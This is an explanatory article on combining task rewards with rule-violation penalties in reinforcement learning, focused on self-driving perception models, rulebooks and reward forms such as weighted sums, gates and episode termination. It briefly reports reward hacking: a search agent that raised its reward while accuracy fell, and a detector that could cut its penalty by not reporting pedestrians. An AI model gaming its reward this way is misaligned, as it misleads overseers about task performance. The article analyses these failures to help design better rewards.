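# Combining task rewards with rule-violation penalties in policy-gradient training, including the training of perception models

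## Rewards, rules, policy gradients and perception models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what happens, and making the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often combines a reward for doing a task with a penalty for breaking rules. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The car's object detector, a neural network that turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, misses the pedestrian. The planner, the program that picks the car's speed and path, relies on that list, so it does not brake. The planner has worked as designed and the fault is in the detector, so any training method that aims to prevent the crash has to change the detector.

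The detector is a *perception model*, a network that turns sensor data into statements about the world. The planner is a *downstream check*, which here means any planner, monitor or rule checker that reads those statements. In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the input the learning system receives at one step, the *action* is its output, and the *policy* maps states to actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. What counts as the action depends on which component is learning. For a planner, it is a braking or steering command. Reinforcement learning can also train the detector, as Fan, Lane and colleagues did in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The image is then the state, the list of boxes and labels is the action, and the planner, the car and the street are part of the environment. For a language-model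 agent, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

The *task reward* pays for doing the job, such as getting to the destination or answering the question. A *rule* is a stated requirement, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, and a *violation score* $v$ puts a number on it: zero when the car keeps the rule, and larger the worse the breach. Multiplying that score by a *penalty weight* $\lambda$ gives the *penalty*, and subtracting the penalty from the task reward gives the *mixed reward*,

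$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda v.$$

A trajectory, $\tau$, is one attempt from start to finish. Its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### The policy gradient

Training has to turn that single number into a change in the network. Write $\theta$ for the network's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, and $J(\theta)$ for the average return of that policy. The policy gradient is

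$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how much a quantity rises when that parameter rises a little. At step $t$ the policy saw state $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, to which it had assigned probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes that action more likely the next time the policy sees the same state. The return $R(\tau)$ sets how far to move, and a negative return reverses the direction. The sum runs over the steps up to the last one, $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories that the policy produces, estimated in practice from a batch of trial runs. The training program then adds a small multiple of the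 result to $\theta$ and starts again. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) developed the theory for policies that have their own function approximator, such as a neural network.

The formula has no term for the planner, the simulator or the rule, as a short derivation shows. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for its action and the environment's probability for the next state. The average return is the sum, over all trajectories, of this probability times the return. Differentiating it requires the slope of the probability, which equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the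 environment's terms in that sum do not contain $\theta$, so their slopes are zero and only the policy's terms remain.

Everything between the action and the reward can therefore stay a black box. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the theorem remarkable because the gradient doesn't require backpropagation through the distribution of states, which makes it feasible to compute. Ordinary network training would require calculating how a small change in a bounding box changes the planner's braking, how that changes the car's motion, and how that changes the violation score. These derivatives aren't available from a planner full of if-then branches or a rule that jumps from "no collision" to "collision". Differentiable controllers exist, but as Fan and colleagues note, they do not yet match good hand-written ones on complex tasks. A policy gradient only requires running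 the hand-written controller and recording the score.

Policy-gradient training requires the policy to act partly at random and to provide the probability of each action it takes. A detector that normally outputs its single most likely answer must therefore sample from its possible answers during training. The training signal is also noisy, because one number summarizes the whole run.

### Baselines, PPO and GRPO

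A small example shows where much of the noise comes from. Suppose the detector reports the pedestrian half the time. When it does, the car brakes and then finishes its route without a violation, earning a task reward of 10. When it misses the pedestrian, the car earns the same task reward but passes so close that the violation score is 4. With a penalty weight of 1, the return is then 6. Because both returns are positive, the plain formula makes a sampled miss more likely, though it reinforces a sampled detection more strongly. If one parameter controls the detection probability through the standard logistic curve, the slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for a detection and −0.5 for a miss, so the two outcomes push the parameter by +5 and −3. The average push is +1, which is in the right direction, but half of the samples push the parameter the wrong way.

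Subtracting the average return, 8, before multiplying gives a detection a score of +2 and a miss a score of −2, and each then pushes the parameter by exactly +1. The number subtracted is the *baseline*, and the result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action or attempt scored than the baseline. The average push is the same with or without a baseline, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because action probabilities always sum to one, so a constant times the slopes of their logarithms averages out to zero. Such a baseline changes only the variance of the gradient, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. In real problems, a common baseline is the output of a second network, the value network, which estimates the return to expect from each state.

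Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with a different difficulty, the size of each update. Trial runs are expensive, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this with the plain formula often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy uses the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. The training program maximises the average of

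$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio within $\varepsilon$ of 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, an action that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, there is nothing more to gain below 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping the average was −0.39, mostly because of one task on which training left the policy worse than random.

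Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, keeps the clipping and drops the value network, typically a second model of about the same size as the first. It samples a group of attempts at the same question, 64 in the original work, and uses the group as its own baseline: an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with returns of 10, 10, 6 and 6 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four break the rule and score 6, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing about the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point: the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the attempts were wrong. In the basic version every step of an attempt also shares one advantage.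 *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that such a baseline cannot assign credit within an episode, which matters when the violation is one bad second in a long drive. (GRPO also subtracts a "KL penalty" for drifting away from a reference model. That term limits change in the policy and has nothing to do with rules in the sense used here.)

A *constrained problem* replaces the penalty with a limit on violations. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected task reward $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le B$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total violation and $B$ is the *violation budget*. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet the budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, because the budget caps an average.

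### Where a rule can act

Both the penalty and the budget apply the rule during training. A shield can also enforce a rule at run time, or a test can check for violations afterwards. Training, shielding and testing give different kinds of protection.

A rule included in the reward shapes the network's parameters during training but is not enforced afterward, so the finished system can still break it. The penalty only makes violations less likely, mainly in situations similar to those the system encountered during training.

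A standard *shield* checks each proposed action while the system is running and rejects the unsafe ones. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, argue that this is unrealistic when sensors are noisy, and propose a shield that raises the probability of safer-than-average actions and lowers that of the rest. In their driving example, the perception network puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the shield makes accelerating less likely. If the network instead assigned a probability of only 0.05 to an obstacle that was really there, the calculated probability that accelerating is safe would be about 0.96, because the logic would be sound but the input wrong.

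A test runs the finished system through a set of scenarios and records how often and how badly the system breaks the rule, without changing its behaviour. It can reveal a failure that training did not fix, provided the scenarios trigger it.

A rule's input matters at least as much as when the rule is applied. A simulator holds the *ground truth*, the actual position of every pedestrian, so a rule applied in training or in a simulated test can flag a near miss even if the detector missed the pedestrian. A shield on a real street has only the perception model's output. If the training penalty is also computed from that output, a detector can lower the penalty by failing to report pedestrians.

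### Why accuracy is a poor target for a detector

A perfect detector would remove this particular danger without any rules, but real detectors make mistakes, and the standard accuracy measures barely distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones. The most common measure, average precision, combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector reports (recall). Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres straight ahead. They estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error that three detection systems made on two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for concern.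 The harmful share is probably even smaller, because their filter for possible collisions ignores lanes, and roughly 90% of the missed cars that it flagged as critical on one dataset were not in the self-driving car's path.

Overlap also doesn't measure how dangerous an error is when the detector does find an object. A box drawn slightly too far away can overlap a truck as well as one drawn slightly too near, but only the first may cause the planner to brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with collision rates in simulation, while a score that also checks whether boxes cover the side of an object facing the car reached 0.93.

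Accuracy is still a useful guide, however. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested sixteen detectors in the same simulated car and found a correlation of 0.90 between average precision and the number of collisions. Giving nearby objects more weight raised it to 0.955. Measures of how far detection errors shift the planned path had lower correlations, 0.77 and 0.65. But half of the detectors were checkpoints from midway through training, and any sensible measure would probably detect such wide differences in quality. A high correlation is also more useful for ranking finished detectors than for deciding which errors to train away.

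Liao and colleagues added a training term to a driving model that learns detection and planning together. The term gives extra weight to the near side of each object. On recorded driving scenes, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5.

A training term that gives more weight to errors about nearby objects assumes that those errors are more dangerous. This is a reasonable assumption, but missing a cyclist approaching from the side can matter more than missing a parked van close by. With a reward that combines task performance and rule-violation penalties, the designer does not have to rank the errors in advance. The planner and simulator determine how each error affects the drive, and missing a parked car adds nothing to the penalty if the drive stays the same. The designer still has to define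 a numerical measure of how badly the car broke the rule.

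## Turning a rule into a violation score

A traffic rule normally separates acceptable driving from unacceptable driving and leaves it there. A penalty needs more, because the training program has to compare one violation with another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a format for this while developing self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, and several later driving studies share it. In their format a rule is a function

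$$v : \Xi \to \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0},$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of *realizations*. A realization is the complete history of one drive, including the movements of everyone else on the road. The function's value is the violation score. Since the input is a whole history, the score can depend on how long a violation lasted or on what came before it.

Censi and colleagues illustrate the choice of function with a speed limit of 45 km/h. The crudest version gives 1 to any drive that exceeds the limit. A better version counts the time above the limit, and a stricter one multiplies that time by the largest excess. Under these three versions, ten seconds at 50 km/h scores 1, 10 or 50, and ten seconds at 90 km/h scores 1, 10 or 450. Under the crudest version, a car that has to speed briefly to escape a danger can't lower its score by slowing down afterwards. The format doesn't classify any outcome as impossible,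 because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to take the least bad one.

A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more severely than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less severely. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, it is better to cross a double white line than to crash, however far the car crosses. The designer can leave some pairs of rules unranked, in which case some pairs of drives are unranked too.

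Ranking rules by priority can change what a car does even when the severity function stays the same. In one test, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. With a single rule that scored every collision by its expected speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there.

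Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum only for rules of equal rank. Wongpiromsarn (2026) similarly points out in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that the usual weighted sum amounts to giving all rules equal rank.

### Four driving rules and their sum

Fan and colleagues took individual rules from this format and left out the priorities. Their four rules, which read the simulator's true state, score a car with speed $u$ and acceleration $\dot u$ at each time step:

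| Rule | Score | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $u^2$ | The distance $d_i$ to object $i$ is practically zero |
| Clearance | $\max(0,\ c_i - d_i)$ | Object $i$ is ahead in the car's lane |
| Unnecessary braking | $\max(0,\ -\dot u)$ | The road ahead is clear |
| Lack of progress | $\max(0,\ k - \dot u/\dot u^{*})$ | The road ahead is clear and the car has room to speed up |

$c_i$ is the required clearance, $\dot u^{*}$ is the target acceleration, and $k$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that target the car must reach. For a pedestrian, the required clearance is the car's braking distance, $c_i = u^2/(2b)$, where $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. For a vehicle moving in the same direction, it is the car's braking distance minus that vehicle's, with a minimum of zero. "Clear" means every object in the lane is beyond the required clearance plus a time buffer. The collision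 and clearance rules sum their scores over all objects ahead in the lane.

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the required clearance to a pedestrian is $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres. A pedestrian 8 metres ahead gives a clearance score of 2. Hitting the pedestrian at that speed gives a collision score of 100, and the clearance rule adds 10 because the gap is zero.

Fan and colleagues sum each rule's score over 0.1-second time steps, then add the four sums. The total mixes squared speeds, metres, accelerations and a ratio, so the units determine how much each rule counts relative to the others, even though nobody chose those weights. The collision score of 100 equals the score for driving 2 metres too close for five seconds, or 50 time steps. Braking at 5 m/s² on a clear road scores 5 per time step, more than twice the score for being 2 metres too close, and the progress rule usually penalizes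 the same braking again.

At low speeds the implied ranking becomes hard to defend. Hitting a pedestrian at 2 m/s scores 4, plus 0.4 for clearance, while a 2-metre shortfall lasting three time steps (0.3 seconds) scores 6. The plain sum therefore ranks the shortfall as worse than the collision, which could never happen under a rulebook with collisions at the top. The relative weight of the two violations also depends on the choice of units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the collision at 10 m/s would score 1,296, while one time step of the shortfall would still score 2.

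In their evaluation, collision and clearance made up at least 94% of the total for every detector they trained, in clear weather and in fog. The other two rules added little, either because those violations were rare or because their units are small.

Fan and colleagues designed the four rules so that their controller obeys them all when it receives the true positions of objects, which lets them trace violations to the detector. Their proof assumes that the same objects stay in the lane from one time step to the next. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb just ahead of the car breaks that assumption, and the car can then violate the clearance rule even with a perfect detector. The pedestrian adds nothing to any score before entering the lane.

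### Flags, severities, margins and probabilities

Suppose the required gap to the car ahead is 10 metres throughout three drives, and a simulator checks it every 0.1 seconds. Common ways of scoring the rule give quite different results:

| Drive | One flag per drive | Flags summed over time | Shortfall summed over time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m gap for 0.1 seconds | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
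| 8 m gap for 5 seconds | 1 | 50 | 100 | −2 |
| 1 m gap for 0.1 seconds | 1 | 1 | 9 | −9 |

A *binary flag* records only whether the car broke the rule. It needs no severity scale and is easy to check. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) used flags to fine-tune a model that turns images and text into throttle and steering commands. For each scene, the training program sampled four candidate actions and projected each one a short time ahead. Each applicable rule scored +1 if the candidate kept it and −1 if not, and the program subtracted a penalty for departing from an expert's action. The share of rule checks the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

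The flags worked best where the right response was simple. The best variant learned to slow down for pedestrians with priority almost every time, which the model had almost never done before this training. But the rate of following-distance violations kept oscillating between 8% and 16%. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the changing traffic and road conditions that the rule depends on. The flag may also have contributed, because it gives a gap half a metre too short the same score, −1, as a gap twenty metres too short. If all four candidates are too close, they all get that score, and the rule can't be used to rank them.

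A flag also doesn't register near misses. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars without observing their size or exact position. A penalty for collisions alone is the same at 1 mm from a pillar as at 100 mm, and detours reduce the reward, so the arm learned to pass with a clearance of only 9.6 mm. Hao then added a penalty term that starts 80 mm from the surface and grows as the clearance $d$ shrinks, $((80 - d)/80)^2$, which gives 0.25 at 40 mm and 1 at contact. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm. With pillars of 55 mm radius instead of the 30 mm used in training, the arm still reached its goal without a collision in more than 88% of attempts, compared with fewer than 10% without the term. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger was a poor substitute for the graded term, since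 it produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The graded term also lengthened the arm's path by about 19%.

Binary scores are nevertheless common in benchmarks. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, has a height score that grows with the excess but gives the same score to any speed above the limit. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that reducing a graded score to a binary one preserves the timing and likelihood of violations but discards their severity.

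*Graded severity* keeps that information but requires choosing a scale. Suppose a crash is unavoidable and braking can halve the impact speed from 10 to 5 m/s. Fan and colleagues use squared speed, so braking removes 75% of the penalty. *How to Brake?* (2025) makes the penalty proportional to relative velocity, so braking removes half if the object is stationary. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses $0.5 + 0.5\,u/u_{\max}$. With a top speed of 20 m/s, that penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.625, or by a sixth. It also matters whether the penalty uses the car's own speed or its relative speed. The squared-speed rule uses the car's own speed, so a car at 10 m/s that runs into the back of one at 9 m/s scores 100, the same as if it had hit a parked car.

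Abouelazm and colleagues also added a graded risk term that grows as the car gets too close to other vehicles and obstacles. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, collision rates were on average 21% lower than with baseline rewards. They also rescaled and reweighted the other driving objectives, so the risk term may account for only part of the improvement.

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, defines a margin called *robustness*. For the simple requirement that the gap $g$ is at least 10 metres, the margin is $g - 10$. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin over time, for "eventually" it is the largest, and for "A and B" it is the smaller of the margins for A and B. A positive value means the system met the requirement, and a negative value means it did not. If $q$ is the robustness, then $\max(0, -q)$ is a violation score.

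This lets a designer score long, complicated requirements automatically. However, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) point out in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that only the most critical moment affects the score. In the table, violations lasting 0.1 seconds and 5 seconds at 8 metres get the same score, so shortening the violation doesn't improve the learner's score. Likewise, improving the margin on one rule has no effect while the margin on another is smaller. Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with averages and put all signals on a common scale. Robustness also depends on the whole trajectory and isn't a sum of rewards for individual steps, a difficulty that Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) describe in *HPRS*. A policy gradient can use a single score at the end of a drive, but then every step shares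 the credit or blame.

The *probability of satisfaction* is the share of drives that keep the rule. The learner gets only a yes or no from each drive. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) tested how much this slows learning. Their simulated agent had to keep moving back and forth between two regions. After 2,000 training episodes, an agent trained on robustness met the requirement in 93.6% of runs, compared with 73.2% for one trained on the probability of satisfaction. They attribute the gap to the "partial credit" that robustness gives to near misses. On the easier task of reaching a single region, both succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

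*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result. In five simulated control tasks, its rewards based on the probability of satisfaction generally led to higher satisfaction rates than robustness rewards. But its method also gave the agent a compact memory of which parts of the requirement it had completed and when. The agents trained on robustness had to infer this from past observations, so the memory may explain much of the difference.

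Bozkurt and colleagues also warn that maximising average robustness can favour a policy that often breaks the rule. For example, a policy with a margin of +1 on every drive averages 1, while one that alternates between +5 and −1 averages 2 but breaks the rule half the time. Cutting the score off at zero prevents a large margin on one drive from offsetting a violation on another, but it also removes any reward for satisfying the rule by a wider margin.

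The probability of satisfying a rule doesn't reflect how severe a violation would be, so a 1% chance of a scratch counts the same as a 1% chance of a death. Averaging a graded score can also hide this difference, because a collision that scores 100 and happens once in a hundred drives has the same average as a 1-metre shortfall for one time step in every drive. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule its own measure of risk, such as the average over the worst outcomes, and a threshold for how much risk is acceptable.

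### Time steps and events

Summing over time penalises long violations, but it makes the total depend on the simulator's time step. Halving the time step doubles the clearance total for the same drive but doesn't change the total for a collision that lasts one step. Long minor violations can also outweigh a single serious one. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle, where the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the one-off penalty for driving into it. At 1 point per 0.1 seconds, waiting for more than ten seconds is penalised more than a 100-point collision. The progress rule of Fan and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it stops counting when an obstacle is close.

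Event-based scoring counts repeated detections of the same event as one violation. *VehicleArena* (2026), a driving benchmark, starts each drive at 100 points and deducts 20 for a near miss with a pedestrian, then waits three seconds before the same type of deduction can apply again. It deducts 5 points for speeding that lasts at least one second but less than five, and 20 for anything longer, so the deduction is the same for five seconds as for five minutes. An at-fault collision or a red-light violation sets the whole score to zero, which is reasonable for grading a finished drive, but as a training signal would leave any violations after a red-light violation unpenalized.

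### Ambiguous and conflicting rules

Many rules don't specify numbers. The UK Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed and following distance to the conditions, and Dagda and colleagues had to turn this advice into thresholds. They multiply a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. Fog on a wet road therefore requires no more distance than the worse of the two would alone. A model trained on this score learns one possible reading of the Code.

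Some rules never become usable scores. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules, but the ones for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that can never register a violation. Including them in a compliance rate would overstate how well the car follows the rules. Other rules in the list measure how closely the car follows a recorded expert drive, which is not a legal or safety requirement.

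Clear rules can still conflict. Berducci and colleagues describe a racing car that must stay above a minimum speed and below a maximum steering angle. On a tight enough bend, a car that obeys both rules hits the wall. They rank safety first, then finishing the lap, then comfort, which includes the speed and steering limits.

Such rankings get harder to agree on as the list grows. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered every priority open to debate except putting human safety first, and argued that regulation, after public discussion, should set those on safety and liability, rather than engineers. *ScenicRules* (2026) instead fits the order to data. Its algorithm tries swapping the priorities of pairs of rule groups, keeps the swap that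 most improves agreement with human judgements of example drives, and stops when no swap helps.

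## Choosing how the task reward and the penalty combine

Suppose training could produce only three driving policies. Policy A earns a task reward of 10 per drive with 3 violations, policy B earns 6 with 1 violation, and policy C earns 5 with none. The policy that training favours depends on how the designer combines the two numbers, and five forms are common:

| Form | What training maximises | Choice among A, B and C |
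|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Task reward minus $\lambda$ times the violations | A if $\lambda$ is below 5/3, C if it is above |
| Product or gate | Task reward, cut to zero by any violation | C |
| Ending the episode | Task reward collected before a violation ends the drive | Depends on when the violations happen |
| Strict priority | Fewest violations first, then most task reward | C |
| Budget of one violation | Task reward, with at most one violation on average | B, or a random mix of A and C |

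### The weighted sum

The weighted sum is the mixed reward $r_{\text{task}} - \lambda v$. It produces one number per step, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it without being modified. It also works well when the designer has a specific trade-off in mind, such as how much longer a journey can take in return for a smoother ride.

It typically fails because no weight selects some good policies. The totals for policies A, B and C are $10 - 3\lambda$, $6 - \lambda$ and 5. A beats B at every weight below 2, and C beats B at every weight above 1, so B never comes first, even though it is the best single policy for a designer who can accept one violation per drive. As the weight rises past 5/3, the winner changes from A to C, and the number of violations per drive drops from three to none.

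On a graph of reward against violations, the straight line from C to A passes through a reward of 6.67 at one violation, and B lies below it, at 6. A weighted sum never selects a policy that lies below a line joining two others. If B earned 7, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 1.5 and 2 would select it.

Another problem is that a task reward with no upper limit can grow large enough to outweigh the penalty for any violation, as Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one of the thesis's examples, a taxi can stop illegally for a customer and earn 100, or drive on legally to a nearby parking spot and earn 60. A penalty weight above 40 makes the legal choice better. If fares rose tenfold, the weight would have to exceed 400. If the reward had a ceiling that the designer knew in advance, a large enough weight would always work,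 but a very large weight can teach an agent to do nothing.

A sum also rewards each component separately. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language-model agent that answers questions using a search tool. Its reward was a correctness score (F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer) plus a bonus for "grounding" (the answer's words appearing in the retrieved text), minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. An agent could receive the bonus and avoid all three penalties while giving a wrong answer.

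At training step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, that had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers grew too long. With the length limit doubled, it collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault and that new weights would only have moved the problem. The second collapse rules out truncation as the root cause, but it doesn't show that every other set of weights would have failed.

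### Products and gates

A product makes one component depend on another. In its simplest form the reward is

$$r = g(v)\, r_{\text{task}},$$

where the gate $g$ is 1 when the agent keeps the rule and falls towards 0 as the violation grows. With a gate that closes completely at the first violation, A and B score 0 and C scores 5, and no task reward is large enough to buy a violation. A gate can also include a threshold. If it stays open for one violation per drive and closes at two, B wins with 6, which no weighted sum could achieve.

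Multiplying scores can also encourage a policy to balance two parts of a task. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to move its gripper to a given position and orientation. Position and orientation each get a score between 0 and 1, and the robot earns the product of the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the robot gains little by doing well on one part and neglecting the other.

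Verma repaired the search agent's reward with a gate that depends on correctness:

$$r = F_1 + g(F_1)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}), \qquad g(F_1) = F_1\,\sigma(F_1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It opens gradually because a sudden switch would give an almost correct answer no credit for good behaviour. According to Verma, the agent then stopped raising its reward at the expense of accuracy.

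But this gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus. A completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent searched once or repeated the same search a dozen times, so the search rules only affect the score when the answer is at least partly right. The penalties must also stay small, because if they exceeded the bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer would score less than a completely wrong one. For a safety rule, compliance should control the task reward instead.

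Alcaraz identifies two problems with multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. A violation raises a negative reward, such as −5, to 0, and a second violation has no further effect because the reward is already zero. Multiplying by a half for each violation would give the second one an effect, but the first would still raise −5 to −2.5. Keeping the task reward non-negative prevents violations from raising it. Multiplying by zero can also stall learning, because if every attempt in a group breaks the rule, they all get the same score.

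### Products that follow a ranking

The method of Berducci and colleagues, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), uses products to put safety before the target and the target before comfort. Each requirement has a score $h$ from 0, for the worst violation, to 1, for full compliance. As Berducci and colleagues define the graded version, a shortfall of 2 metres where the largest possible is 10 would score 0.8. With one requirement of each kind, the scores combine into a *potential*, a number that says how good a state is:

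$$\Phi(s) = h_{\text{safe}} + h_{\text{safe}}\,h_{\text{target}} + h_{\text{safe}}\,h_{\text{target}}\,h_{\text{comfort}}.$$

Suppose a car is safe, halfway to its target and scores 0.8 for comfort. Its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. Comfort counts half as much as it would at the target, and if the safety score fell to 0, the whole potential would be 0. The weights therefore change from moment to moment without the designer having to tune them.

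At each step the agent receives a base reward plus the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. The base reward is 1 in a state that meets the target and 0 elsewhere, which by itself gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. The changes in potential provide feedback at every step. Over an episode they add up to the last potential minus the first. The first doesn't depend on the policy, and the standard theory sets the last to zero. Berducci and colleagues use this to prove that, for episodes without discounting, the best policy under the base reward is still the best after shaping.

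The theorem implies that comfort can't affect which policy is best, because the base reward doesn't include it. Berducci and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks and on small racing cars, and report more comfortable behaviour. If the theorem applies, that improvement must come from a change in which policies training finds. A designer who wants a guaranteed trade-off between comfort and speed would have to put comfort into the base reward or a constraint.

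Safety doesn't appear in the base reward either. It affects the best policy only because a safety violation ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any more reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same kind of shaping for the target and comfort but makes safety an explicit constraint.

### Ending the episode

An agent that loses all future reward when it breaks a rule has a reason to keep the rule, even without a separate penalty. The lunar robot's training used a graded version of this idea called Constraints as Terminations. Training maximises

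$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right],$$

where $\delta_k$, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a violation at step $k$ ends the stream of rewards. It grows with the severity of the violation, measured against the largest violation of that rule so far in training. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues capped it at 0.25 for soft limits, such as joint torque and foot slippage. For hard limits, such as tipping over or hitting something with the robot's body, any violation was meant to end all further reward.

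This form works with ordinary PPO and doesn't require a separate value network for each rule. It measures each violation against its own maximum, so there is no need to convert newtons and metres per second into a common unit. But when several violations occur at the same step, only the worst one counts.

The size of the penalty depends on the agent's expected future reward. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about 100. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ then reduces it by 25, and one a tenth as severe reduces it by 2.5. If the smaller violation gains the agent more than 2.5, the best policy commits it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues accordingly describe their soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain. The penalty is smaller for an agent that is doing badly, and if its expected future reward is negative, it gains by ending the episode.

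Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that termination undermines any other penalties in the reward. Suppose the reward at one step is $r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, $\psi$ is the power that the joints use, and $\lambda$ is the weight on power. Multiplying by the survival factor for that step gives

$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi) = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi.$$

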